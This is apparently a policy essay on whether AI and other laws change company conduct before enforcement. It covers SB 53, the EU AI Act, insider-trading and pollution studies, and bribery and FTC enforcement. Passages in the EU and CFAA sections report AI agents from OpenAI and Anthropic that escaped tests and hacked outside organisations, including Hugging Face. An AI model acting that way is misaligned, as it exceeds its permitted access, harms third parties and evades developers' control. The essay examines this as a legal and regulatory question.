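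The threshold affects detection as well as punishment. If developers must report only incidents that have hurt someone, the state learns of near misses only when a developer or a victim chooses to report them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks and concludes that California still needs stronger means of evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

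### The EU AI Act before and after August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

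For a year, companies had legal duties but no enforcer. This is close to a natural experiment on whether a law matters without enforcement, but a seriously flawed one, because everybody knew when the enforcement powers would begin. A company that complied in the first year may have been preparing for enforcement in the second.

During that year the Commission relied on persuasion. It offered a voluntary code of practice that set out how to meet the duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission had said it would place more trust in signatories and send other companies more requests for information. A company could therefore sign to have an easier time once enforcement began.

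Providers did less well on the training-data summaries, which anyone could check. Many published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later deadline for older models may excuse some of them. There may also be a parallel with New York's missing audits, because a detailed list of training data would help copyright holders sue. Still, the contrast fits the premise about unenforced laws fairly well, because most of the leading companies took a step that promised lighter supervision, while many providers neglected a duty that brought no such benefit.

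The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In a Euractiv article of August 26, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that the first formal requests for information had gone out that week. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

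The requests varied with the company's model and its past behaviour. Virkkunen said the Commission wrote about copyright to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Others did not have to, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This resembles the approach Ayres and Braithwaite describe, in which a regulator makes formal demands of companies that won't engage in conversation.

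Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the Commission's supervision very cooperative until August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he read the requests as a sign that officials now expected companies to have their documents ready. This suggests that the threat became more credible to at least one adviser of AI companies, though it doesn't show that any model became safer. The better test will be whether the missing summaries appear.

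The legal power behind these requests is much greater than in New York or California. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to every breach the article covers, including ignoring a request for information, although Christoph gave a ceiling of 1% for that.

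For a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's estimate. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A company with turnover below about €1.7 billion could gain €50 million by breaking the rules and still profit after paying the maximum fine. To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and let it respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

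The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, which has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, work in its AI safety unit, according to an answer Virkkunen gave to the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit with the new powers at 36 people. Both numbers are far below the 160 that Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, thought the Office would need by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission was adding staff as enforcement began (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

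The Office can also draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, and confidential channels through which employees of AI companies, and businesses that build on their models, can report violations. A report from a single engineer could make up for a good deal of missing staff, because the people who build a model know things about it that inspectors could not easily find out.

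No provider had faced a fine under these rules when the requests went out, so companies had to judge the Commission's willingness to enforce them from its other work. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argued that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, though Christoph offered no measurements of what the platforms changed.

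The AI Office has also described informal dialogue as its "first tool of choice", and the European Commission said in an FAQ that in one important way, nothing would change in August. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, a regulator should start with dialogue and go further when it fails, though companies could take these statements as a promise of leniency.

### Does the Act reach models that are still in testing?

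By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

The doubt arises because the duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the market. On a narrow reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use has not been placed on the market, whatever it does during a test. The Commission would then have the power to impose large fines but no violation to impose them for. The reporting threshold had a similar effect in California.

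There are decent arguments on the other side. The Commission's FAQ says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. Its notice on enforcement lists AI acting outside human control among the risks the rules address. It may also matter which model did the hacking. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a combination of models, and KQED's account distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently already released, from a more capable, unreleased model. If Sol was on the European market, OpenAI already had duties to manage its risks, and the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had met them without first winning the argument about unreleased models.

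OpenAI notified the European Commission of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. California's SB 53 did not require the company to report the hack to the state. OpenAI may have thought the AI Act applied, or it may have preferred not to dispute this with a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine it.

Even where the Act clearly applies, the Commission may struggle to prove that a company managed its risks badly. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued that providers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions. An official can read every document a company sends and still not know which tests it chose not to run. Martino Lena proposed a public classification of such choices, so that the Office could compare them across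 companies.

### Scoring the three laws

The scores below are judgements about how each law stood in late 2026.

| Part of credibility | Local Law 144 | SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Weak: up to $1,500 per violation per day, with no power to demand records | Weak: up to $1 million per violation | Strong: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, plus access to models and withdrawal from the market |
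| Capacity | Weak: the city found one problem where auditors found at least 17 | Uncertain: the state still needs stronger means of evaluating models | Moderate: about 40 safety staff, with outside experts |
| Willingness | Weak so far, though the city has promised to improve | Uncertain: no public answer to the Midas complaint in February | Moderate: formal requests within a month |
| Ability to prove a breach | Weak: employers decide whether the law covers them | Mixed: depends on how precisely a company words its own plan | Strong for refused requests, weak for poor safety decisions |

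If New York City hired more investigators, it would find more of the obvious breaches, but employers could still say that their software fell outside the law. Preventing that would require changing the law's definition of the software it covers, or giving the department the power to see how employers use the software. California's law is limited instead by the size of its penalties. Even if the attorney general sued over every breach and won every time, a large developer might still treat the penalties as a minor expense, unless the lawsuits also drove away customers or led to other claims.

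In the EU, the Commission will probably find it easiest to act against a company that ignores a request for information. A missing answer is easy to prove, and the Commission would not have to settle what "safe" means or whether the Act covers a model in testing. Euractiv reported that if a request goes unanswered, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. If a company ignored both requests and paid no fine, other companies would learn more from that than from the 3% fine the Act allows.

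## What changes when a law is passed and when it is first enforced

It is hard to test whether an unenforced law changes anything, because most laws come with some enforcement from the start. Laws against insider trading, which is trading shares on information a company has not made public, are an exception. Many countries passed these laws years before they prosecuted anyone under them, so researchers can study what followed the ban separately from what followed the first prosecution.

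### Insider trading in 103 countries

For *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Bhattacharya and Daouk contacted the stock exchanges and national regulators of all 103 countries that had a stock market at the end of 1998. They asked when each country had banned insider trading and when it had first prosecuted someone under the ban, successfully or not. They got answers for every country, which took a year and up to five reminders.

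| Countries | With a stock market | With a ban | With at least one prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Emerging | 81 | 65 | 20 |
| All | 103 | 87 | 38 |

Decades could pass between a ban on insider trading and the first prosecution. By the paper's dating, the United States banned insider trading in 1934 and brought its first case in 1961. Sweden banned it in 1971 and first prosecuted it in 1990, and Malaysia did so in 1973 and 1996.

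They studied the effect on the cost of equity, the return that investors require for holding a country's shares. Insider trading should raise it for two reasons. Dealers who stand ready to buy and sell shares lose money to insiders, so they charge everyone more to trade. Large shareholders may find it easier to profit from managers' tips than to monitor the managers. Other investors want a higher return to make up for both.

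Nobody can observe a required return directly, so Bhattacharya and Daouk estimated it in four ways. They used the returns shares had actually earned, the same returns adjusted for risk, a calculation from dividends and their growth, and bankers' ratings of each country's credit.

| How they estimated the cost of equity | After the ban | After the first prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns | No significant change | Fell by about 7 percentage points a year |
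| Returns adjusted for risk | No significant change | Fell by about 7 points |
| Dividends and their growth | No significant change | Fell by about 6 points |
| Country credit ratings | No significant change | Fell by about 0.3 points |

A fall of 7 points is very large, but most of it came from the many emerging markets in the sample, where shares returned 18% to 28% a year. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. When the researchers compared countries month by month, a method that requires weaker assumptions, the effect of prosecution was no longer statistically significant for actual returns or dividends, though it remained significant for the other two measures.

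One of their results fits the premise less well. Share trading, relative to the size of the market, rose after both bans and first prosecutions, though it rose more after first prosecutions. A ban might therefore have an effect by itself. But the researchers tested bans and prosecutions one at a time, and they counted every year after a ban, including the years after the first prosecution. Some of the increase they attributed to bans may have come from prosecutions.

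Bhattacharya and Daouk argued that a country's first prosecution can move its whole stock market because it shows investors that the country has gone from never enforcing the law to sometimes enforcing it. The chance of later prosecutions, p in the expected-penalty formula, then jumps from roughly zero. They had complete records of prosecutions for only three countries, where the estimated effect of the first prosecution was about 25% larger than that of the second. With so few countries, the estimate for the first was not statistically significant.

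### Are investors responding to the prosecution or to other reforms?

A government that starts prosecuting insiders may also be cleaning up its courts, opening its markets to foreigners and hiring better officials. Investors might welcome these other changes and care little about the prosecution. Bhattacharya and Daouk controlled for the opening of markets and, less precisely, for shareholders' rights, but still declined to say that prosecution had caused the fall.

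Their doubt came from their own fourth measure. Bankers rated a country's credit more highly after its first insider-trading case, and the researchers could see no direct reason for this. They suspected that something they had not measured was making the country more attractive to outside investors. They also thought that governments probably enforce these laws when the cost of equity has become too high, in which case some of the later fall would not be due to enforcement.

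Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, returned to the problem with a model in which bans and prosecutions could depend on corruption, law and order, the quality of the bureaucracy and the past cost of equity. The objection was partly right, since countries were more likely to ban insider trading, and to prosecute it, when law and order or the bureaucracy improved. But the estimates still linked an enforced ban to a lower cost of equity, in both developed and emerging markets. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the model could adjust only for the reforms its measures captured.

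A better answer is to find countries that changed their rules at different times for reasons unrelated to their markets. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) did this in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* by studying two European Union directives, one on insider trading and market manipulation and the other on what companies must disclose. An EU directive requires each member state to write certain rules into its national law by a deadline. Member states put each directive into force on different dates over two or three years, largely because some national legislatures are slower than others.

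The researchers measured liquidity, meaning how cheaply and easily investors can trade a share. It rose by around 10% after each directive took effect. Other local reforms could explain this only if they had improved liquidity across 26 countries, each time just as that country's new rules began. The researchers also compared companies on regulated markets with similar companies in the same country whose shares traded on markets that the directives mostly did not apply to.

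The same rules worked better in some countries than in others. Christensen and colleagues measured how strictly each country implemented the directives, based on its supervisors' powers, penalties, enforcement actions and staff growth. Liquidity rose most in countries that combined strict implementation with a history of good regulation. It did not rise in countries where both past regulation and implementation of the new rules were weak. Strict implementation added a significant benefit only where earlier regulation had been good, so a country with a poor record could not gain credibility just by hiring staff.

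This is good evidence that the same legal duties have different effects depending on how strictly countries enforce them. It is a little weaker than the evidence on the directives' average effect, because countries did not choose their level of strictness at random. Still, it fits the premise that a law changes little if nobody is expected to enforce it.

In the EU, better supervision improved liquidity before the first enforcement action, which is evidence against the cruder claim that nothing changes until somebody is punished. Investors apparently expected regulators with good records to use their new powers. In the insider-trading study, a first prosecution may have mattered so much because investors in many emerging markets had no other reason to expect enforcement.

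It is not always clear when a law starts to have a practical effect. A later critique that shares its main title with the EU study, *Capital-market effects of securities regulation*, points out that Christensen and colleagues dated the rules against market abuse from when countries signed them into law. An earlier study by Cumming, Johan and Li dated the same rules from when the authorities had working agreements and computerised surveillance in place. Both studies found that liquidity improved, which is reassuring about the rules as a whole but makes it harder to say how much of the benefit came from signing them and how much from starting the surveillance.

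### Conflicting evidence from finance

Some research suggests that the wording of the law also matters. In *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World*, Beny (2006) found that countries with stricter insider-trading laws generally have more liquid markets and more accurate share prices. The reform objection applies more strongly to this comparison than to the EU study, because countries that write strict laws probably differ from others in many ways. But the text very likely makes some difference, since a prosecutor can't enforce a penalty that the law doesn't contain.

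Bhattacharya and Daouk summarise a study by La Porta and colleagues as finding that disclosure rules and private lawsuits helped stock markets, while enforcement by public officials had little effect. However, La Porta and colleagues measured public enforcement by asking lawyers in 49 countries about the regulator's formal position, such as its independence, its power to demand documents and the criminal penalties available. A regulator that had never used its powers could score as highly as one that used them every week. The study therefore tested something closer to law on the books than to enforcement. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers who counted regulators' staff and budgets instead did find a link between enforcement and how well markets perform.

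More recent research also examines whether enforcement improves markets or healthy markets merely attract more enforcement. *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) reports that better data and statistical methods have established that enforcement affects markets. Some of the evidence comes from studies of how the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses its resources and which cases it brings.

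*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) uses records from 530 SEC investigations to study how insiders trade. This is more direct evidence of their behaviour than share prices and trading costs, which reflect what investors think. After two events that raised the penalties insiders could expect, for reasons apparently unrelated to their trading, insiders traded less aggressively, traded earlier and concentrated on more valuable tips. This is what the formula predicts, since a small tip is no longer worth the risk but a large one may be. The records cover only people the SEC investigated, so they probably miss anyone the higher penalties deterred completely.

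Enforcement does not improve every outcome, either. In *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness*, a study of 48 countries, Fernandes and Ferreira (2009) found that share prices in developed markets reflected more information about individual companies after a country first enforced its insider trading ban. Emerging markets showed no significant change, because insiders had been an important source of the information in prices and enforcement largely removed their contribution. The cost of equity still fell, so a government that judged its law by only one of these outcomes could easily misjudge it.

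### Can an unenforced law be worse than none?

Bhattacharya and Daouk's 2009 paper suggests that an unenforced law can be worse than no law. In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country banned insider trading but did not enforce the ban. There was no significant change in developed markets.

The explanation depends on two conditions. The law must address a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by breaking a rule whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all kept it. Some people must also be willing to obey the law even if nobody enforces it. Suppose two traders each get 3 if both obey and 1 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 0. With no law, both cheat and get 1. With an enforced law, both obey and get 3. With an unenforced law, one trader obeys and the other cheats, so the one who obeys gets 0, which is less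 than with no law.

Investors also suffer only if the remaining cheats do more damage than the larger group did before. Bhattacharya and Daouk argued that this can happen with insider trading. When every insider trades, competition keeps their profits too low to justify paying for really good information. Once the law-abiding insiders stop, the others face less competition and earn enough to justify buying better information, so outsiders lose more to them than they lost to the whole group.

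The evidence for this is suggestive. The result held when the researchers replaced the division between emerging and developed markets with a measure of corruption or of controls on foreign capital, but not when they used the share of foreign investors, the protection of small shareholders or a survey measure of trust, though they had little data on the last two. They also had to assume how fast people stop expecting an unused law to be enforced. In their model, this expectation falls to 37% of its full level after one year without a case and to 5% after three. Results were similar with a simpler measure that treated a law as unenforced until its first case.

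Counting prosecutions has the same weakness as counting fines, as Bhattacharya and Daouk acknowledged. A country whose regulators settle cases privately, or deter everyone by watching the market closely, would appear in their data as not enforcing its ban.

They also warned against applying the result to every law. It holds only when breaking the rule protects a person from others who break it, as owning a gun might in a town where everyone is armed. They argued that pollution doesn't fit, because a factory doesn't protect itself from its neighbours' smoke by producing its own. The result could apply to some AI safety rules and not others. A company that skips tests to avoid losing customers to a rival that skips them is protecting itself, so an unenforced testing rule might shift business to the least careful company. An unenforced security rule would be less likely to backfire, because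 storing models insecurely doesn't protect a company from rivals that do the same.

### One fine at a paper mill

Pollution is also a good test of the premise because there are records of what companies do, as well as of what investors think of them. In the United States, large pulp and paper mills have permits that limit what they may discharge into rivers, and they must regularly report their discharges to regulators. State agencies do much of the enforcement under the same federal statute, the Clean Water Act, so researchers can hold the basic law constant and see what happens when one state's regulator fines a mill.

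Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, used mills' monthly records of two common kinds of water pollution to separate a fine's effect on the mill that paid it from its effect on other mills in the same state. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. For example, if 3% of a state's monthly reports had shown a violation, one more fine would cut that to about 1%.

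Nearly all of this reduction came from mills that had not been fined, since each state had many more of them and they reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attributed this to the regulator's reputation, arguing that the fine convinced other mills that the regulator was more willing to impose fines than they had thought. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

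This supports the premise more directly than the finance studies do, because the mills changed their conduct while the law stayed the same. But a regulator that imposes a fine may also be getting tougher in other ways, and the mills could be responding to all of it. The mills also reported their own discharges, so a fine could in principle have led some of them to report less honestly, although false reporting is a crime and a risky way to avoid a fine.

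A regulator of AI companies would find this effect harder to reproduce. The paper mills had similar equipment, numerical limits and a regulator they dealt with routinely, so they could learn a good deal about their own risk from another mill's fine. Other AI developers would learn less from a fine for a badly designed safety test, unless they ran similar tests and knew what had been wrong with that one.

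### Law alone, sanctions alone and mixtures

Findings from a single industry might not apply to others. Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, systematically reviewed research on deterring corporate crime, which they defined broadly enough to include many regulatory offences. They divided the interventions into laws, punishments, other action by regulators (such as inspections and education) and combinations of these.

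Laws alone did not reliably reduce offending, as the premise predicts, but neither did punishments alone. Only combinations of measures had a consistent deterrent effect, on both companies and the individuals in them. The reviewers thought regular inspections, together with some cooperation or education, were a promising approach for regulators.

The review therefore casts doubt on the view that a few large fines would be enough. It fits better with the idea that enforcement matters, because inspections raise the chance of being caught and education helps companies understand what counts as a breach. Without either, other companies may see a punishment as bad luck. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid also combines punishment with other measures.

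The "law alone" results do not fully isolate the effect of unenforced law, because a company may expect inspections after a new statute passes even if a researcher records only the statute. The studies are also hard to combine because many can count only the offences that officials detect. If inspections deter some violations but also lead officials to detect more of the rest, a successful programme can look like a failure.

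### Harrington's paradox

Companies appear to break environmental law much less often than they would if only expected penalties mattered. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) describes this puzzle in American pollution control. Regulators rarely inspected most sites and seldom imposed a fine when they found a violation, yet most companies seemed to comply most of the time.

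Harrington showed that this need not be strong evidence against the premise, because a regulator can get more compliance from a small penalty if it treats companies differently according to their records. It rarely inspects companies with good records and forgives a first violation, but it then moves the offender to a watch list. It inspects companies on that list often, fines them for violations, and removes them only if they comply.

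Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and the law caps the fine at $2 million. If every company had a one-in-three chance of inspection each year, the expected fine would be about $670,000, and the company would skip the safeguard.

Now suppose the regulator uses two lists:

- On the ordinary list, a company has a 20% chance of inspection each year. It pays no fine for a violation but moves to the watch list.
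- On the watch list, it has a 40% chance of inspection and pays $2 million if the inspector finds a violation. If the inspector finds none, it has a one-in-four chance of returning to the ordinary list.

A company on the watch list faces an expected fine of $800,000 a year, which is still less than the cost of the safeguard. But if it keeps violating, it stays on the list and faces that expected fine every year. If it values each year's money at 90% of the year before, those expected fines total $8 million in today's terms. If it complies whenever it is on the list and violates whenever it is off, its expected cost is about $7.6 million. So it complies while on the list, where it spends two-thirds of its time in the long run.

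On average the regulator still inspects this company one year in three. It never collects a fine, yet it gets two-thirds compliance, where inspecting everyone equally would have got none. The company obeys because it could be fined, but an outsider who saw no fines might conclude that it was obeying an unenforced law.

Harrington's explanation only partly supports the premise. The company in this example complies after the regulator catches it, then violates the law again once it is off the list. The model does not explain why another company would install the same safeguard and keep it for years despite never having been on the list. Targeting also depends on good records and on inspectors who can recognise a violation, so New York City could hardly have run such a scheme for its hiring law.

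### Companies that do more than the law requires

Part of the answer may be that companies also have to get along with their neighbours. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), by Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia, and found that most had gone beyond their legal duties in several ways.

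The researchers attributed much of this to the pressure to keep a "social licence", the acceptance a company needs from local people, campaigners and the wider public to operate without constant trouble. A mill that loses it may face protests, hostile publicity and opposition when it next wants to expand. Social pressure and managers' attitudes explained the remaining differences between mills better than differences in regulation did.

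Kagan and colleagues still credited tighter regulation and growing political pressure with large improvements over three decades, which had also made the mills more alike. In other work on the same industry, they found that the social and legal licences reinforce each other, since angry neighbours can complain to a regulator or campaign for stricter rules. A company that does more than the law requires may partly be trying to keep the law from changing, and may also want a safety margin. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-compliance*, found that even mills normally well within their limits cut their discharges further when regulators fined others.

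Fourteen mills are too few to show how common this is, and managers may tell interviewers more about good citizenship than about cost. But the study shows that fear of the next fine is not the only thing that motivates companies. The loss of public acceptance is part of L in the expected-penalty formula.

### Laws as signals of a norm

A statute might also change conduct by showing people what others expect of them. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams described two ways this could work without any penalty. A law can help people coordinate, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road because they expect others to. People can also learn from a legislature's ban that many others disapprove of something or think it dangerous.

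A new legal duty could settle an argument inside a company. An engineer who wants more testing can point to the statute, and a manager who agrees no longer has to justify the cost on their own. The law might also reassure companies that would prefer to test more but fear being the only one to do so, though only if they believe their rivals will obey it.

Bhattacharya and Daouk, who produced the best-known evidence that enforcement matters, similarly assumed that some people obey a law even when it isn't enforced. Their argument that an unenforced law can do harm works only if this is true. They suggested that these people might have moral objections to breaking the law, fear their friends' disapproval or be unusually averse to risk.

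When a bill passes and a company changes course, it is difficult to tell whether the company has learned that the public disapproves of its conduct or expects the law to be enforced. The law's signal about public norms can also fade if officials ignore open violations for years, because companies may reasonably conclude that the legislature was not serious about the law.

### What survives of the premise

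Companies can respond to a law before anyone is punished for breaking it. EU markets responded to new rules before the first case, and paper mills did more than their permits required. The premise is therefore more accurate as a claim about expectations. A law that companies do not expect anyone to enforce has a weak and uneven effect, and mostly influences those that already had another reason to comply.

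Passing a law probably has less effect when companies gain a lot from breaking it and outsiders can't see the breach. Insider trading is profitable and hard to see, which may be why bans alone did so little. Pollution from a paper mill is easier to notice, because neighbours can see and smell it. For an AI company, cutting short an expensive safety test is more like insider trading, since few people outside the company would know. Failing to publish a safety plan is more like the mill's pollution, because anyone can check whether the plan exists.

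An unenforced AI law would therefore be more likely to produce published plans than thorough tests. Even publication isn't guaranteed, as New York's missing hiring audits suggest. But most of the employers there had no campaigners checking their websites, whereas OpenAI had the Midas Project.

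## How prosecutors' priorities change what a law means to a company

A company's chance of being punished depends on the choices of particular officials, who leave office, change their minds and answer to voters or a president. A statute can therefore be dangerous to a company one year and nearly harmless the next, even if its text stays the same.

### Who decides, and why courts stay out of it

In a federal criminal case, the US attorney for the district or a specialist section of the Justice Department in Washington decides whether to charge. Under the Justice Manual, the department's internal rulebook, prosecutors should bring a case when they believe someone committed a federal crime and the evidence will probably secure a conviction. They may decline if the case serves no substantial federal interest, if another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively, or if a civil remedy would be adequate.

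For companies, prosecutors following the Manual also weigh how widespread the misconduct was, whether the company reported it, and how much charges would hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. They look at the quality of the company's compliance programme, both when the offence happened and when they decide whether to charge. Prosecutors' discretion therefore gives companies a further reason to spend on compliance, since a good programme can persuade prosecutors to settle instead of prosecuting. But a defendant can't enforce the Manual in court, and new leadership can rewrite it.

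Courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. It took a similar view of regulators in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after the Food and Drug Administration refused a request from prisoners sentenced to death to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Court said judges should presume that they cannot review such a refusal, because an agency has to weigh its resources, chance of winning and other priorities, which it understands better than a judge does, and because an agency that does not act is not using its power to coerce anyone.

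Under *Heckler*, Congress can still write a statute that says when an agency must act, and a court might intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. These exceptions are hard to prove. In practice, a company can go to court if officials treat it too harshly, but if they are too lenient, its victims usually can't make them bring a case.

### Nearly fifty years of a bribery law

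The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. It also requires companies with securities listed in the United States to keep accurate books and adequate financial controls. Congress passed it in 1977, after more than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments worth over $300 million. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission brings civil ones against listed companies. Congress amended the Act in 1988 and 1998, but the ban on bribery is still much the same.

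Officials hardly used it for more than two decades. The two agencies together averaged about three cases a year up to 2000. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 5 cases in 2004 and 74 in 2010.

The surge was partly a product of legislation, although the bribery ban itself had not changed in those six years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made executives certify their companies' accounts, which led more companies to find and report bribes. Other rich countries had agreed in a 1997 convention to ban foreign bribery too, so American prosecutors no longer seemed to be putting their own country's exporters at a disadvantage. Prosecutors had also begun to settle with companies through agreements that suspend the charges while the company pays and reforms, which let them close many more cases than they could have taken to trial.

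Companies spent heavily in response. In 2007 the largest penalty under the Act was $44 million, which Baker Hughes, an oil services company, had agreed to pay. The next year Siemens, the German engineering group, agreed to pay American authorities $800 million, and it expanded its compliance staff from fewer than 100 people to more than 500. Walmart settled in 2019 for about $282 million, and said it had spent more than $900 million, about three times as much, on investigating the matter and improving its compliance. In the expected-penalty formula, this spending belongs to L, the losses other than the fine, and a company can incur it without being found guilty.

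None of this spending proves that companies paid fewer bribes. *Foreign Bribery: Incentives and Enforcement* (2017), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, used cases brought between 1978 and 2013 to estimate that a company that bribed had only about a 6% chance of facing charges, and that bribery was still profitable on average. To remove the gain, penalties would have had to be about nine times larger, or the chance of being caught close to 60%. When prosecuted companies lost a lot of market value, the loss came mostly from accompanying charges of financial fraud, so investors seem to have cared more about being deceived than about the bribes.

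Share prices can also respond to a law before officials enforce it. Stefan Zeume, in *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017), found that British companies operating in very corrupt places lost value relative to others when Parliament passed the UK Bribery Act in 2010. Prosecutors did not use the act's new corporate offence against a company until years later. This is evidence against a strict version of the premise that a law does little until officials use it. But investors may have expected Britain to enforce the act as the United States was then enforcing its own anti-bribery law.

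On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop opening investigations under the Act for 180 days, review existing ones and write new guidelines. He said in the order that enforcement was putting American companies at a disadvantage. In April, prosecutors dropped charges against two former executives of the technology services company Cognizant, who were awaiting trial.

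The pause ended early, on June 9, when Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, issued guidelines telling prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies or threatens national security. The guidelines also told them to focus on individuals and leave routine business courtesies alone, and required a senior official to approve each new investigation. In August the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which gave up about $4.7 million in profits. Although the statute had not changed, a company whose bribes had not taken a contract from an American rival now had much less to fear than a year earlier.

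It is hard to tell how much companies relaxed. A four-month pause is too short to show up clearly in compliance budgets, and tariffs were moving share prices at the same time. Law firms widely advised clients to keep their compliance programmes. If companies did so, it was probably because the federal government could suspend only part of the threat. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery case, so a bribe paid during the pause could lead to charges under the next president. Other countries could also prosecute. In April 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reminded businesses that a breach of the federal Act could also violate the state's unfair competition law.

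### A consent order that lasted a year

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has reversed itself on AI more completely. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Most were against companies that had exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, was more unusual. The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool for generating customer reviews filled them with specific details that users had never supplied, making it easy for users to deceive shoppers.

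Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 barred it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The commissioners had split three to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, objected to holding a company liable for a tool with lawful uses just because customers might misuse it.

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That July, the White House told the agency in its AI plan to review past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, finding that the original complaint had not shown a violation. The wording of the statute's ban on unfair or deceptive practices had not changed since Rytr settled.

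Ferguson's FTC finalised the DoNotPay order, so the agency had not stopped enforcing the law against AI companies. It had dropped the theory that a developer can break the law by selling a product that makes harm easy, but kept the theory that a developer may not lie about its own product. An AI company could not have learned this distinction from the statute, but it could have foreseen the reversal from Ferguson's dissent.

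The FTC's priorities may have moved again since then. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2, 2026) noted reports that the agency was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. An unsafe test does not clearly fit either theory. The FTC could rely on the surviving theory to charge a developer with misleading customers about its security, but to charge it with building something dangerous, the agency would need an argument closer to the one it dropped.

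### Can careless testing be a hacking crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not clearly say whether someone who is reckless about causing a break-in commits an offence, which gives federal prosecutors discretion. Its main offences require someone to access a computer "intentionally" or "knowingly" without authorisation, so recklessness about whether the break-in happens isn't enough on the statute's ordinary reading. The Act mentions recklessness only for damage. A person who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it commits a more serious offence than one who damages it by accident.

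This helps explain why former officials disagree about the testing incidents. Michael Zweiback, who thought the department could act against reckless testing, had in mind an agent that gets loose and does substantial damage to other companies. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended any of this. Raj thought that even if an agent acted intentionally, prosecutors would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company.

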